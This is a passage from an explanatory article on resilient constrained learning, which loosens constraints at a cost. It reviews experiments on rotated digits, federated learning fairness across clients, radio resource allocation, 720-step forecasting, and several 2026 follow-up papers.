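Augerino, a method designed to learn symmetries from data, was 2.4 points more accurate than the resilient method on fully rotated digits and slightly less accurate on the other four datasets. On shifted digits, a classifier trained with fixed limits was less accurate than one with no constraints, and relaxing the limits more than recovered the loss. On all five versions of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the resilient method was the most accurate.

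The gains over fixed limits are modest, between 0.1 and 1.5 points on MNIST. A linear relaxation cost did slightly better than the quadratic one on the three Fashion-MNIST variants where Hounie and colleagues compared them. A linear cost is equivalent to a fixed penalty weight, so these results don't show that the gains come from a rising marginal cost.

### Who bears the relaxation

Loosening a mistaken symmetry requirement hurts nobody, but loosening a limit in the federated learning test can hurt the client it protects. Hounie and colleagues divided the training images among 100 clients that trained a shared model, and kept only 10% or 20% of the images from three of the ten classes. Before relaxation, the limit on each client's loss was 0.1 above the average.

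They ranked the clients by test accuracy under each method and compared clients of equal rank. The baseline was an earlier federated method with constraints. The last two columns below give the gap between the best and worst client. Gains, losses and gaps are in percentage points.

| Data | Rare-class images kept | Ranks that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss | Gap, baseline | Gap, resilient |
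|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 | 35.8 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 | 32.0 | 41.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 | 28.6 | 50.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 | 28.6 | 45.8 |

Most ranks gained a little and a few lost a lot. The 77% figure is a share of ranks, and the client in 50th place under one method may be in 80th under the other, so the share of individual clients who did better could differ from 77%.

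Hounie and colleagues describe this as sacrificing the performance of outliers to benefit the majority. In the first row of the table, average accuracy was 81.5% with both methods, so relaxation widened the gap by more than ten points without raising the average. On Fashion-MNIST, the average rose by 0.8 and 0.6 points.

The relaxation cost can prevent most of this harm. One ablation on Fashion-MNIST, with 10% of the rare-class images kept, used a cost that depended only on the largest relaxation of any client. The gap fell from 50.6 points to 28.1, slightly below the baseline's. Average accuracy also fell, from 93.4% to 92.7%, compared with 92.6% for the baseline, so this cost removed nearly all the benefit of relaxation along with the harm. A designer whose limits protect people should consider this trade-off when choosing the form of the relaxation cost, and should look at the worst-off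 person's result as well as the average.

### Radio networks

The same update had already appeared in work on radio networks. Naderi Alizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro (2022), in *Learning Resilient Radio Resource Management Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, trained a controller for several transmitters that interfere with one another. Every millisecond, the controller set each transmitter's power and chose which of its users to serve. It maximised the total data rate, subject to a nominal minimum rate for each user, with a quadratic penalty for loosening that minimum. A fixed minimum can be impossible to meet for a user far from any transmitter, and the designer can't easily tell in advance which users this will affect.

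The networks had 40 users and between 4 and 10 transmitters. The main measure of fairness was the 5th percentile rate, which 95% of users exceed. The resilient controller did much better on this measure than three standard algorithms, but two of them achieved a higher average rate. A controller trained with 4 transmitters and 40 users kept its advantage in networks of up to 10 transmitters and 100 users.

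During training, Naderi Alizadeh and colleagues saved the version of the controller with the best 5th percentile rate on separate validation networks, which favours the controller on that measure. They didn't test the same controller with fixed minimums, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of relaxation.

As in federated learning, the limits loosened most for the worst-placed users, here those with weak signals or strong interference. These users still did better than under the standard algorithms, which don't enforce a minimum rate. So a loosened guarantee is worse for them than a strict one that the network can meet, but it can be much better than none. The average relaxation shrank as transmitters were added, because more users had one nearby.

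The controller used policy gradient on sampled channel conditions to learn which user to serve, so this application is the closest of these to sample-based reinforcement learning. The problem is still easier than a general CMDP because the controller's choices don't affect how the radio channels change.

### Forecasting with hundreds of limits

The test with the most constraints is in forecasting. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro, 2024) sets a separate limit on the prediction error at every future time step, so a 720-step forecast has 720 constraints. The paper tests eight kinds of model on nine datasets with four forecast lengths each, or 288 settings in all.

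In one setting, the model Autoformer had to predict exchange rates 720 steps ahead, with the same error limit at every step. With fixed limits, it violated every constraint from about step 341 onwards, even though the multipliers for those steps grew large. With relaxation, the hardest limits loosened and the multipliers were smaller. The solution was more feasible overall and had a lower peak in test error around step 150.

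For several of the models, but not all, the resilient version had the most even errors across the forecast. The published figures for each method use the best of six constraint levels. The experiment shows that the resilient method can handle hundreds of limits at once, which the reinforcement learning tests don't show. Loosening the limits on distant steps is also easy to justify here, since forecasts usually get less accurate further ahead.

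### Uses in 2026

Two papers from 2026 apply relaxation to constraints on individual training examples. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a separate limit for each example. Its method uses a quadratic relaxation cost and, like the leaky multiplier update, never computes the relaxations explicitly. As the cost coefficient grows, the relaxed problem approaches the original problem with strict limits.

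*Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves that capping the multipliers is equivalent to loosening a small number of the constraints. A lower cap reduces the penalty for relaxation, so the limits loosen more, but it improves the statistical guarantee. In the paper's illustration, capping stopped a few difficult examples from distorting a fitted curve. The earlier method used as the baseline in the federated experiments also clips large multipliers. If the clipping took effect in those runs, they compared two forms of relaxation rather than relaxation with strict limits.

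*From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) instead fixes the penalty for violations in advance. It trains a controller for vehicles that must stay on the road and avoid one another, which is sometimes impossible just before a crash. The penalty grows linearly with the violation, at a rate set above the constraints' multipliers, so the controller satisfies every constraint whenever it can, whereas a quadratic penalty would loosen them needlessly. To keep the rate high enough, the method fixes the sum of the weights on the controller's other goals.

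Ding and colleagues left sample-based algorithms to future work, and no version for deep reinforcement learning seems to have appeared by December 2026. Adding the relaxation step to an existing system would take only a few lines of code. Nobody has tested how the relaxation behaves when a policy can meet a limit but learns to do so slowly. The multiplier would rise early in training and loosen the limit, which would tighten again only if the policy kept improving. Since the leak also caps the penalty, a policy that earns enough reward by breaking the limit might never learn to meet it.
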